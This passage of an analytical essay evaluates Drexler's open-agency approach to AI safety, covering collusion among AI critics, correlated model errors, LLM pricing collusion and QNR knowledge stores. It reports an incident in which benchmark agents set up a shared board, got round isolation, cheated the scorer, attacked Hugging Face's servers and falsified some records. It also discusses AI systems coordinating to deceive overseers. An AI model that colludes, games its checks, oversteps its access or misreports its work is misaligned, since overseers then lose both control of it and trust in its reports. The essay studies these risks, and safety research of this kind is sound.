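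Human checking has also begun to slow work down. Anthropic says in its June essay, *When AI Builds Itself*, that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Human code review has become the bottleneck, and Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, the rule on which Gwern based his prediction that owners would remove human checks. The pressure he described is therefore real, though companies may not give in to it, and so far Anthropic reports no work at AL5. It does warn investors that parts of its research may become hard for any person or group to understand and control. If that happens, people who still have the authority to decide could be approving work they no longer understand.

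Anthropic's leaders made a strategic decision about pace in late 2026. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model in research on more capable ones. This fits Drexler's view that strategic decisions allow time for thought. But Amodei had written in October that holding back an earlier model for four months probably used up much of a lead over rivals. As Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains, outsiders can't verify either the original date or the delay, and Anthropic alone decides when its preparations are good enough.

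### A test that would separate the two views

The comparisons of single agents and groups mostly use questions with known answers, but Drexler and Ngo disagreed about large projects. A better experiment would use one general model in two arrangements. In one, developers would train it on whole projects and let it plan and act throughout. In the other, copies of it would fill the separate roles of an open agency. Both would get the same money, computing power and hours of human attention for projects lasting weeks, and judges would score the results and count harmful steps. If the open agency performed within a few per cent of the single agent, Drexler's claim that safety requires little loss of performance would look sound. If it fell further behind as projects grew longer, Ngo would be right that some tasks are hard to divide.

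Anthropic plans to update its index regularly, so the index could provide a second test without an experiment. Drexler's forecast is consistent with AI leading nearly all research tasks while people supervise. If Anthropic and its competitors start moving work to AL5 even where supervision takes little effort, people will have given up decisions that he expected them to keep.

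## Whether AI systems keep to their tasks and do not collude

Dividing an open agency's work among several AI systems provides no protection if the planner and its critics collude, because the agency then works like a single agent.

In section 20 of the 2019 report, Drexler gave his reasons for expecting separate AI systems not to collude. He was answering a familiar objection to using superintelligent systems on safety problems. The objection was that people could not trust any one system's answers, and that if they used several systems to check each other, the systems would conspire to deceive them. Drexler accepted the first part, treated every system as a possible deceiver, and asked how to arrange a group of systems so that deception would fail.

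### Conditions that make collusion fragile

Drexler listed five conditions that help participants collude and five opposite ones that hinder them. He revised the argument for AI safety researchers in 2022 and added a sixth pair, on communication. His later essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* reprints the revised list. The six conditions that hinder collusion are:

- Many participants: a plot needs the silence of everyone who could reveal it. If each system keeps silent with a probability of 0.9, independently of the rest, a plot among three survives 73 per cent of the time and a plot among twenty only 12 per cent.
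- Sensitivity to defectors: a single objection is enough to stop a plan. The colluders then have to win over every critic, whereas under majority rule they need only just over half.
- Diversity: systems with different training histories and opposing objectives have less basis for an agreement. For instance, a critic that earns points for each flaw it finds loses points by keeping quiet.
- Constrained communication: systems exchange information only through a few channels that designers have chosen, so they have little opportunity to make a deal.
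- Single decisions: each system answers one question from a fixed starting state, remembers nothing afterwards and cannot see most of what the others do. It can't reward a loyal partner or punish a disloyal one.
- Lack of shared knowledge: a system that does not know who will check its answer, or what they already know, can't count on their help.

A textbook model from economics shows why repeated dealings matter so much. Suppose *N* firms agree to keep prices high and share a profit of *M* equally in every period. A firm that secretly undercuts the others takes all of *M* once, after which the agreement collapses and nobody earns anything. If a firm values the next period's profit at δ times this period's, it gains by keeping the agreement when

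M / [N × (1 − δ)] ≥ M, which means δ ≥ 1 − 1/N

Two firms need a δ of at least 0.5 to sustain an agreement, and ten need at least 0.9. With only one period, δ is zero and no agreement holds.

Drexler thought developers would want most of his conditions anyway, because several proposers and critics produce better answers, fixed models without memory give more stable results, and telling a system only what its task requires is natural. He concluded that using a larger number of untrustworthy systems could make the whole safer. His argument assumes that developers can control what information reaches each system.

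Drexler also considered a worst case in which isolated superintelligent systems deduce that others like them exist and all conclude that they should cooperate. He argued that such systems would also deduce that systems unlike themselves exist, including competitors and adversarial judges, and would recognise that deception is risky or infeasible.

### Objections to the 2022 version

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI safety writer, objected that if twenty entities much smarter than people can all do better by cooperating, people should not expect to make them betray one another. Each entity could model how the others think and cooperate with those it expects to do the same. People could not take part in this cooperation because they can't model the entities well enough.

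Drexler answered that dismissing a promising approach "calls for something like a theorem". His opponents claimed that all arrangements of systems would collude, while he claimed only that some would not, so an example of systems colluding does not refute him. He also cited the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote in 2015 that he had not yet seen an explicit argument that collusion would be robust. Drexler still knew of no such argument in 2022.

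Drexler's logic is sound, but knowing that a safe arrangement exists is not enough for developers. Another commenter thought that copies of one model were reasonably likely to collude and that nobody yet knew how to prevent it. Drexler agreed that designers must sometimes treat copies as a single source of information, but pointed out that many roles call for different systems anyway. Designers can also make it harder for copies to collude. Copies without a shared clock cannot coordinate the timing of their actions, and auditors can rerun a copy from a saved state to see how it behaves in other circumstances.

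The same commenter doubted that anyone could restrict communication between models on the internet, and noted that language models learn from much of the same text. Drexler replied that each of these problems disables one of six mechanisms in some cases, which is reassuring only if the mechanisms fail separately.

Commenters also argued about how strongly the systems' goals must conflict. Suppose two AI systems each want to control the future, and each values its own control at 1 and being switched off at 0. If a system is no more troubled by its rival's victory than by being switched off, it gains from joining the rival against people and tossing a coin for the prize, because an even chance of control is worth 0.5. It becomes indifferent only if it values the rival's victory at −1:

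0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0

The systems therefore aren't enemies merely because their goals differ, and Yudkowsky thought developers had far too little control over goals to give two systems exactly opposite ones. Drexler's design avoids this problem if a critic cares only about finding flaws in the plan it is given, since such a critic gains nothing from controlling the future. This leaves the older question about bounded goals, which is whether training produces critics like that.

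Yudkowsky thought it unwise to make AI systems look for each other's deceptions, because they would have to think about other minds and about deceit. He considered it much safer, though still doomed, to build one system that works on a single engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts thinking about minds. This is a serious objection to Drexler's approach, because its AI critics need the skills that Yudkowsky wanted to keep out.

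Another commenter questioned whether large numbers of AI systems help, arguing that dictators keep their inner circles small because a larger circle makes it easier for a rebel to gather enough support for a coup. Drexler replied that defectors make large conspiracies harder. The two claims are compatible, because large numbers protect people only if a single defector can stop the plot. A plot that needs everyone's silence becomes harder with each extra person, but a coup needs only enough supporters, so every extra courtier is a possible recruit.

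### What independent critics are worth

Critics can also fail together without colluding, by making the same mistake. Suppose three critics each miss 20 per cent of bad plans. If their errors are independent, all three miss the same plan in only 0.8 per cent of cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If their errors are identical, all three miss it in 20 per cent of cases, the same rate as one critic alone.

Real critics fall somewhere between. In a simple model, the three respond as one in a share *s* of cases and independently in the rest:

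P(all miss) = s × 0.2 + (1 − s) × 0.008

If *s* is one half, all three critics miss the bad plan in 10.4 per cent of cases, thirteen times the rate for independent critics. Ten critics would still miss it in about 10 per cent, because adding critics does not help with mistakes that all of them make.

Adding critics also causes more false alarms if each critic has a veto. Three independent critics that each wrongly reject 10 per cent of sound plans will together reject 27 per cent of them. Designers therefore gain more from making critics differ than from adding similar ones.

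### How far models' mistakes coincide

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on shared mistakes. The researchers took models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and the other, Helm, from Stanford University. For every pair of models, they counted how often both had chosen the same wrong option on the questions both had answered wrongly.

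| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average had an agreement rate about 13 points higher, while sharing a company added only 2 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, accuracy added 5 points and sharing a company added nearly 7. If the pattern continues, critics will become less independent as they become more accurate.

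Kim and colleagues also tested models as judges of other models' answers. A judge that grades against its own answers marks a wrong answer as right whenever it has made the same mistake. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the judge's own company.

Their hiring simulation comes closest to the problem of several critics all missing the same thing. Twenty firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been independent, about 0.3 per cent of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have been rejected by every firm. In the simulation, around 20 per cent were. Shared error accounts for only part of the gap, because some of these applicants may have been unsuitable and some firms drew the same model.

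Agreement on wrong answers does not show how often two models fail on the same question. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) combines the two by dividing the number of cases in which both models give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one is wrong. Suppose two models each fail on 20 of 100 questions, fail together on 10, and give the same wrong answer on 6 of those. The leaderboard measure counts only the 10 shared failures and gives 6/10, or 60 per cent. The combined measure counts all 30 questions that at least one model fails and gives 6/30, or 20 per cent. For critics that only pass or reject a plan, the overlap in failures matters most, because any two that miss a flaw give the same wrong answer by passing the plan.

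Newer models still share errors, though the evidence is weaker. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models got the same six questions wrong, and they were confident in their shared mistakes. But in one comparison, GPT-4.1 and a Claude model missed only 12 of the same questions, and their tendency to choose the same wrong option was not statistically significant. Flawed questions might also explain some of the overlap, according to the paper.

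*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a stronger effect. Models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent.

That last figure gives Drexler some support, because he wanted any single critic to be able to stop a bad plan, which a majority vote does not allow. But a lone correct critic is useful only if people can recognise that it is right, and the paper found no way to do this from the answers alone. The critics in Drexler's proposal would have to explain their objections well enough for a person or another system to check them.

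### Sellers that keep prices high

Economists have tested a form of collusion that requires no secret messages. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) distinguishes two ways sellers can collude to keep prices above the competitive level. In overt collusion they say they intend to cooperate, and in tacit collusion they coordinate without saying so.

Language models can collude without being instructed to. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Fish and colleagues had models set prices in repeated competition and found that prices and profits rose above the competitive level. The agents avoided price cuts partly because they expected rivals to retaliate. Small changes in the prompts substantially affected how high prices went.

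*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) comes closest to testing Drexler's conditions. It used language-model agents as sellers, instructed them to be patient, and varied how many there were. It then compared their prices with the level at which no seller could gain in a single round by changing its own price.

| Sellers | Price above that level |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 36% |
| 4 | 11% |
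| 5 | 3% |

Collusion was weak with five sellers, as Drexler would expect, but stronger with three than with two. Pairing agents with different degrees of patience reduced collusion. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program, which learns the value of each action by trial and error, eliminated it. The Q-learning program could not interpret the language model's attempts to signal cooperation.

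This result supports Drexler's view on diversity, but it may not apply to an open agency. A critic has to understand a plan to judge it, so designers can't prevent collusion by choosing critics that don't understand what the planner is doing.

Having several participants was also less effective at preventing collusion in another experiment. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five firms, all run by GPT-4, chose how much to produce. Prices averaged 12 to 32 per cent above the competitive equilibrium, mainly because the leading firms cut their output, and every firm earned at least as much as it would have in equilibrium. Tests with six firms gave similar results. The two studies used different games, so they don't show how many participants it takes to make collusion less likely, but a handful of identical models is evidently not enough to prevent it.

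Each seller in these experiments pursues its own profit, which gives it a reason to keep prices high as long as the others do. The AI critics Drexler proposes would instead be rewarded for exposing others. Still, each seller could have gained immediately by undercutting its rivals. The agents colluded anyway because they met repeatedly and could see one another's prices, two conditions Drexler says to avoid.

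### The Hugging Face incident

The pricing agents kept to the rules of their game, but OpenAI's agents broke theirs in July 2026, during an evaluation of hacking skills called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into one target program through one specified weakness and was told that any other approach would fail. OpenAI intended the agents to work in complete isolation.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how AI agents collaborated while working on a benchmark. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible to complete in the specified way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, discovered one another and set up a message board. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging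 Face and break into its servers.

They mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation scored them so that they could pass by cheating. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined in. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out, but the attack continued.

The agents also divided the work. One sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods, and others ran experiments for the group that could ruin their own chances of passing. METR found falsified records of actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it read, all of them small tests. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people rather than the automatic scorer.

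Most of Drexler's conditions were missing:

| Condition | During the incident |
|---|---|
| Many participants | Present: about 1,200 agents |
| Sensitivity to defectors | Absent: the attack did not need everyone |
| Diversity | Largely absent: about 95% were copies of one internal model, with similar tasks |
| Constrained communication | Intended, but the agents got round it |
| Single decisions | Absent: agents exchanged messages for days |
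| Lack of shared knowledge | Lost once the message board existed |

The evaluation also had no agents assigned to expose others, so the incident does not refute Drexler's claim about diverse systems with opposing roles. It does show that large numbers of agents are not enough to prevent collusion, and why the dictator example matters, because the extra agents became recruits.

The incident also exposes a weakness in Drexler's reply that each objection disables only one mechanism. Once the agents could communicate, they gained shared knowledge, dealt with each other repeatedly and saw what the others were doing, so a single failure removed several safeguards. Drexler had asked in 2015 which safety measures fail independently.

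METR had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, which made it hard for people to check what had happened. It delegated much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also run about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident. These readers often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing, and one failed to say plainly that a malicious action was deceptive. METR noticed no specific lies but could not rule them out. An open agency that uses the same model for its critics and planners would face the same uncertainty.

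Each agent's assignment was bounded in the ordinary sense, in that it concerned one program, allowed one approach and ended with a score. But stating a limit in the instructions does not ensure that a system will keep to it. An agent with an impossible task could pass only by going outside the limits, and if its training had mainly taught it to pass, it would have treated the limits as obstacles. Drexler's definition of a bounded task was stricter, since he wanted developers to penalise resource use and side effects during training. OpenAI withheld some details of how it had trained the main model, so outsiders can't tell how far the training met that standard.

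The experiments that agents ran on behalf of the group are harder to reconcile with Drexler's account. A system that cared only about its own bounded task would not risk failing it to help others. But some of these agents believed they had already disqualified themselves and so had little to lose. A researcher also told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, and that training may have carried over. Either way, the assigned task did not reliably predict what the agents would do.

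### A test with diverse systems

A decisive test would compare shared mistakes and deliberate collusion in the same experiment. In a sealed simulation, planners would write plans, some with hidden flaws, and three critics would judge them. The researchers would repeat the test with three sets of critics: copies of one model, models from different companies, and systems with separate training data, different designs and opposing objectives.

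In half the runs, critics would earn points only for finding real flaws. In the other half, all three would earn more if none of them reported a flaw, though any one could still gain by speaking up. The effect of collusion would be

P(all miss, with the temptation) − P(all miss, without it)

Suppose each of three critics misses 20 per cent of the flaws. If their errors were independent, only 0.8 per cent of the flaws would escape all three. If 6 per cent escape all three when the critics have no temptation to collude, they share some errors even without colluding. If that figure rises to 15 per cent when they are tempted, collusion accounts for the additional 9 percentage points.

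Researchers could repeat the test with each new generation of models, and again after giving the critics a way to communicate. Drexler's case would be much stronger if the difference stayed near zero for the diverse group as the models became more capable, and Yudkowsky's would be much stronger if it rose towards the level seen in the copies.

The diverse group would be the hardest to assemble. Language models learn from much of the same text, and the leaderboard results suggest that their errors become more alike as they improve. Somebody would have to pay to train capable models on separate material mainly to make them differ, and a company that wants the most accurate model for its money has little reason to do that.

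## Whether knowledge held outside the model is easier to read and correct

Even an independent critic can judge only what it can read. In his 2022 post *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research*, Drexler claimed that QNRs, his graphs of linked embeddings, could let people see more of what an AI system knows, help the system learn what people value, and let people correct it by editing the store of knowledge it relies on. He hedged all three claims and said at the top of the post that it contains no theorems.

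### Reading, values and editing

The first claim depends on separable units of meaning. In a network's weights, one fact is spread over many numbers, and each number contributes to many facts. In a QNR, a node or a small group of nodes should stand for one thing, and the links should show how things combine. The format does not guarantee such tidy graphs, but Drexler expected it to favour them and thought that training could strengthen the tendency. The explicit references he had stressed in 2021 would also help a reader.

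He described three degrees of readability:

- At best, the graph follows the meaning of ordinary sentences, and a program can translate it into English with some loss.
- Some graphs describe things that English conveys badly, but people can grasp the outline from a diagram, a picture or a demonstration.
- In the worst case that Drexler thought plausible, people recognise the topic and little else. They can tell that an entry is about stars rather than molecules, or humans rather than trees, but its content is "substantially opaque".

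In the worst case, knowing an entry's topic would help an auditor very little, because an entry about humans might explain how to treat an illness or how to deceive a patient. An operator could still use topics to withhold every entry about humans from a system that designs aircraft, without understanding any of those entries, much as Drexler proposed in 2015. He expected topics to remain distinguishable at some level of detail, possibly a coarse one, even if machines categorized the world very differently from people.

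To teach a system values, Drexler returned to his 2019 idea of training a model on human writing to predict how people judge events. He wanted the model to preserve disagreement. Suppose 60 of 100 people approve of a doctor who hides a diagnosis from a frightened patient, and 40 disapprove. If approval counts as 1 and disapproval as −1, the average is 0.2, the same as if everyone mildly approved. A richer model would record both groups and their reasons.

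Drexler also noted that a model trained on a fixed collection of text has no opportunity to manipulate the people whose reactions it predicts. Bengio's predictor later relied on a similar safeguard. But the text records what people say, which can differ from what they mean, what they think, and what they would think after more reflection. Drexler called the questions this raises deep but familiar and did not claim to have answered them. This benefit also does not require graphs, since by Drexler's own account in 2023, language models had learned to predict human approval from ordinary text.

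The third claim is the most specific to an outside store. If each rule or fact has its own entry, people can correct a system by changing entries. Drexler cautiously compared this to editing a set of statements. The correction applies to every system that consults the store, whatever rewards those systems received in training. The store has no goals that would lead it to resist an edit, though an agent that uses it might.

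Drexler suggested training frequently used content into a system's network, but he did not discuss how this would make that content harder to correct. Editing the external store would not change what the network had already learned, so edits would have the least effect on the knowledge that systems use most. Developers would have to track which entries were trained into which network and retrain that network after an important correction.

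Entries may also be less separate than they look. Suppose an encoder produced the embedding for "boy" after reading the whole sentence about his measles. An editor then learns that the boy has an allergy instead and replaces the "measles" node. The graph now appears correct, but the "boy" node may still contain information about a contagious disease, and a program that reads it may advise keeping him home from school.

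### Knowledge that moves into the network

A commenter on the 2022 post thought this sort of leakage would happen on a much larger scale. The argument, which the commenter called "conservation of computation", goes roughly as follows:

1. A powerful learner, left to itself, will probably represent the world in complicated ways that don't fit a simple graph.
2. Suppose developers make it use simple graphs of pieces that people understand, and it performs just as well as before.
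3. The complicated representation must then still exist, in whatever parts of the system the developers did not constrain.

For example, a hospital's graph might contain sensible statements about fevers and rashes, while the network that uses it bases admissions on patterns nobody has seen. An auditor who checked only the graph would find nothing wrong. The commenter expected the problem to grow as training becomes more powerful, because a stronger search is better at finding somewhere to put useful knowledge, but still thought QNRs could give a helpful rough picture of an AI system's knowledge.

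Drexler replied that he did not understand the phrase "conservation of computation", but agreed that the distribution of computing, learning and capacity shapes where knowledge ends up. He rejected the assumption of a single agent with a single search algorithm because he pictured many systems, each with little more capacity than its job requires. A cleaning robot with a small network has no room for its own theory of chemistry, so it has to look things up. Drexler accepted that systems which act skilfully or converse fluently would contain opaque networks, and he expected the shared store to complement the knowledge in those networks rather than replace it.

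The reply is good for small networks. DeepMind's small retrieval model, which performed about as well as GPT-3, is some evidence that knowledge can move out of a network when capacity is scarce. But developers have since built large general models and put them in many roles, and those models have plenty of room for unwritten knowledge. Drexler's concession about skills also matters, because persuading people and finding weaknesses in a computer system are both skills. They would remain in the weights, and an auditor would particularly want to know about them.

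Researchers could test part of the objection by altering entries in a store and asking questions that depend on them:

reliance on the store = answers that follow the altered entries / entries altered

If the researchers alter 200 entries and 150 answers change to match, reliance is 75 per cent. In the other 50 cases, the system either answered from its weights or failed to find the entry, and the researchers could tell which by checking what it retrieved. If the commenter is right, answers from the weights will become more common as networks grow. The test covers only facts, so even a perfect score would not show what skills the network contains.

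Such a test requires agreement on what a QNR is, and readers struggled to say. One had asked Drexler for a mathematical definition. Another read parts of the full 2021 report and still could not define the central idea precisely or think of enough examples to fill in the rest. Drexler's definition covers both a neat graph with one concept at each node and a dense tangle that nobody can interpret, so his claim about readability could be true of the first and false of the second.

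Drift in the meaning of embeddings complicates correction as well as search. After developers retrain the encoder, earlier corrections may no longer mean what their editors intended, so someone would have to recheck them.

### McCluskey's qualified support

Peter McCluskey, who wrote the 2022 review *QNR Prospects*, was more hopeful, although he warned that the subject pushed the limits of his understanding. He guessed that the difficulty of finding a particular belief in one huge network grows roughly in proportion to the amount of knowledge stored there. In a QNR corpus, he thought, the difficulty of understanding one concept would grow at worst with the logarithm of the number of concepts, *K*:

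one large network: difficulty ∝ K

QNR corpus: difficulty ∝ log K

If *K* rises from a million to a billion, the first difficulty grows a thousandfold and the second grows by half (log 10⁹ / log 10⁶ = 1.5). McCluskey put a question mark after this estimate. A logarithm reasonably describes the time needed to find an entry with a good index, but understanding the entry could take much longer if its meaning depends on many others.

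As McCluskey read it, Drexler's report also implies a way to avoid the argument over whether people or training should decide how to divide up a system. Human languages already reflect many decisions about which concepts get a word. A system that starts from those concepts has boundaries that people understand, and nobody has to design each one. This partly answers Ngo, who thought that people aren't clever enough to choose good divisions. The answer weakens as machines add their own concepts, which is also where Drexler expected QNRs to outdo human language.

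McCluskey had assumed that a new AI system would at first know too little to understand a goal such as doing what humanity wants. His main hope was that, with a rich corpus available from the start, developers might state that goal in terms the system could look up. But he asked what would happen once the system could alter the entry describing its goal. An AI system with permission to write to the store could corrupt it as easily as people could correct it, so the operators would need to strictly control who can edit what. McCluskey said he had moved from thinking this approach to alignment was hopeless to feeling confused about it.

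He expected QNRs to help any agents learn faster. He was also slightly concerned that publicising the idea would speed up AI development, though he thought other researchers would probably arrive at it anyway. In a later comment under Drexler's post, he judged that QNRs might modestly speed up AI progress while helping alignment somewhat more.

In his 2025 essay *Large Knowledge Models*, Drexler similarly bet that better knowledge would lead to better outcomes, though he acknowledged that it would accelerate military technology and job losses as well as medicine. Neither he nor McCluskey offered a way to help people who oversee AI without also helping people who build dangerous agents.

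### Retrieval of ordinary text

Developers did move knowledge out of their models, but mostly as plain text. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program uses embeddings only as an index to find passages relevant to a user's question, then puts the text of those passages into the prompt.

In *LLMs and Beyond*, another essay from 2025, Drexler wrote that this works well enough to be useful. Elsewhere he wrote that OpenAI's Deep Research, which alternates between searching the internet and reasoning, produces credible reports. By contrast, he thought attempts to correct the knowledge inside language models by adjusting their machinery and training had gone badly. Text retrieval already provides much of what he had promised from QNRs. An editor can replace a passage, delete it or attach a source to it without retraining a model.

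Correcting a passage does not guarantee a correct answer. Let *r* be the chance that the program finds the right passage, *u* the chance that the model uses it properly, and *m* the chance that the model answers correctly from its weights when the search fails. Then

P(correct) = r × u + (1 − r) × m

If *r* is 0.9, *u* is 0.95 and *m* is 0.5, the system is right about 90 per cent of the time, even if every passage is true. If somebody has just corrected an error that the model also learned in training, *m* may be close to zero for that question, which would lower accuracy to about 86 per cent.

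Repeated errors are harder to correct. If forty documents contain the same false statement, an editor who corrects one leaves thirty-nine for the program to find. In a graph where every statement about the boy's illness points to the same node, one edit is enough. Drexler's structure therefore has an advantage over a collection of text, provided the program that builds the graph recognises that all forty documents refer to the same boy.

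Drexler himself objected to text because a model has to reconstruct a passage's meaning each time it reads it, without the context the passage came from, and because restating complex ideas in words loses precision. He therefore proposed "large knowledge models", which would retrieve bundles of embeddings instead of text. Each bundle could refer to its sources and to other bundles. He suggested adding graph databases for named things and their relationships, which vector databases handle poorly.

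The two essays never use the term QNR, but they reuse its two components, embeddings and graphs, in the form of databases that companies already run, which makes the idea easier to build. Drexler was still describing a possibility, and he presented no working system or comparison with text retrieval.

The new proposal also depends more on accumulated reasoning, because programs would draw conclusions from stored knowledge and store those too. If each step is right 98 per cent of the time, a conclusion that needs twenty successive steps is right only about 67 per cent of the time (0.98²⁰). Drexler wanted every conclusion to include a record of its derivation, so that people could trace a mistake and find whatever else depended on it. He also wanted programs to favour conclusions supported by independent lines of evidence.

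Agreement among language models is poor evidence that an entry is true, because models choose the same wrong answers far more often than chance would explain. Records of where each claim came from therefore matter more than a vote among models. Drexler took some comfort from the similar answers that models from different companies and countries give to most factual questions, which he attributed to their learning about the same world. He also expected several competing knowledge models rather than one, which would limit the damage from a false entry in any of them.

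Drexler wanted these stores to model what people claim to know, including evidence and controversies, without simply declaring what is true. One of his examples is molecular manufacturing. He says few informed experts doubt that it is physically possible, and he expected better integration of knowledge to end outdated controversy about it. A neutral store might do that, or it might record that the dispute over the technology's practical prospects is still open.

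### Reasoning in vectors

Some researchers have gone further and let models work in vectors instead of words. Meta's Large Concept Models, published in December 2024, use the sentence as their basic unit. A fixed encoder turns each sentence into an embedding, the model predicts the embedding of the next sentence, and a fixed decoder turns that prediction into text. This resembles Drexler's plan for training QNRs, but it uses a chain of embeddings instead of a graph. A person can decode any step but can't find the nurse and the boy at separate nodes, because one vector holds the whole sentence.

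In another approach, a model feeds an internal vector back into itself at each step of its reasoning and doesn't choose a word until later. Drexler cited both methods in *Large Knowledge Models* as signs of progress in the kind of work he had in mind. A model that uses the second method is harder to oversee than one that writes its intermediate reasoning steps in words, unless someone also supplies a reliable way to translate the vectors.

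Researchers have had some success reading the vectors inside existing models with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite each internal vector as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of concepts. According to Drexler's summary in *LLMs and Beyond*, a vector at one position in a text typically breaks down into dozens of concepts, out of millions in the dictionary. Some of these concepts cover both text and images. For example, one that responds to insecure code also responds to images of people getting past security measures.

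This is possible because spaces with thousands of dimensions have room for an enormous number of nearly unrelated directions. For two random vectors with *N* dimensions, the typical size of the cosine between them is

1 / √N

In a space with 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/64, or 0.016, in size. Drexler calculated that such a space can hold more than 10²⁰ vectors with no two having a cosine above 0.15. Suppose an internal vector is 0.8 times the direction for measles plus 0.6 times the direction for child. Its cosine with the measles direction is about 0.8, while its cosine with an unrelated concept such as invoice is about 0.02, so it is easy to tell which is present. Related concepts are harder to separate. If chickenpox has a cosine of 0.9 with measles, it scores about 0.7 on the same vector although nobody mentioned it. The autoencoder has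 to identify measles and child as the better explanation of the vector.

These results make Drexler's hopes for readable embeddings more plausible, since they suggest that people could learn more about an opaque entry than its topic. He predicted in 2022 that methods which partly explain ordinary networks would work better on QNRs. The results also reduce the advantage he claimed, because the networks he wanted to supplement are no longer as opaque as they were in 2021. But an autoencoder analyzes a network's temporary activity as it handles one input, and does not produce a list of the facts in the network's weights that somebody could check and edit.

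### What people can read without a translator

Drexler argued that QNRs would be easier to interpret than knowledge stored in a model's weights. Models now also write plans, notes and reasoning in ordinary language, which is easier to read than weights and so sets a higher standard for any new medium.

| | Weights | Store of vectors and graphs | Plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a person read one item? | Not directly | Through a translation, or by topic only | Yes |
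| Can a person correct one item? | Poorly so far | Yes, if items are separable | Yes, but copies may remain |
| Can an item carry its source? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can it express more than words do? | Yes | Yes | No |

A person can check a sample of plain text directly, but an auditor needs a network to translate a QNR. If the translation leaves out something important, the auditor cannot discover this by reading it more carefully. Comparing translations from two networks with different training would help, though both could make the same errors.

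Even text is not easy for people to review. When METR investigated the Hugging Face incident, its investigators left much of the reading to AI systems, but they could check those systems' reports against the original text. If the agents had exchanged vectors, the investigators would have needed a trustworthy translation before they could check anything.

A store on the scale Drexler imagined would be far larger. At ten seconds an entry, one person would need more than 300 years without sleep to read a billion entries. Checking a random sample would reveal common problems but could easily miss rare ones. If one entry in 10,000 is dangerous, a sample of 1,000 has less than a 10 per cent chance of including any. Programs would have to do most of the searching in either medium, and explicit links and sources would make that easier. Developers could therefore keep the original text as the record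 that people consult and correct, and rebuild the graph from it whenever the text changes. They would then lose the ideas that only the graph can express, and Drexler considered the ability to express such ideas one of its main attractions.

If models reason better or more cheaply in vectors than in words, developers will have a reason to stop using words, whether or not anybody can read the vectors. A graph with separate concepts and recorded sources would then be much easier to oversee than a stream of unlabelled vectors, though harder to read than the text it replaced.
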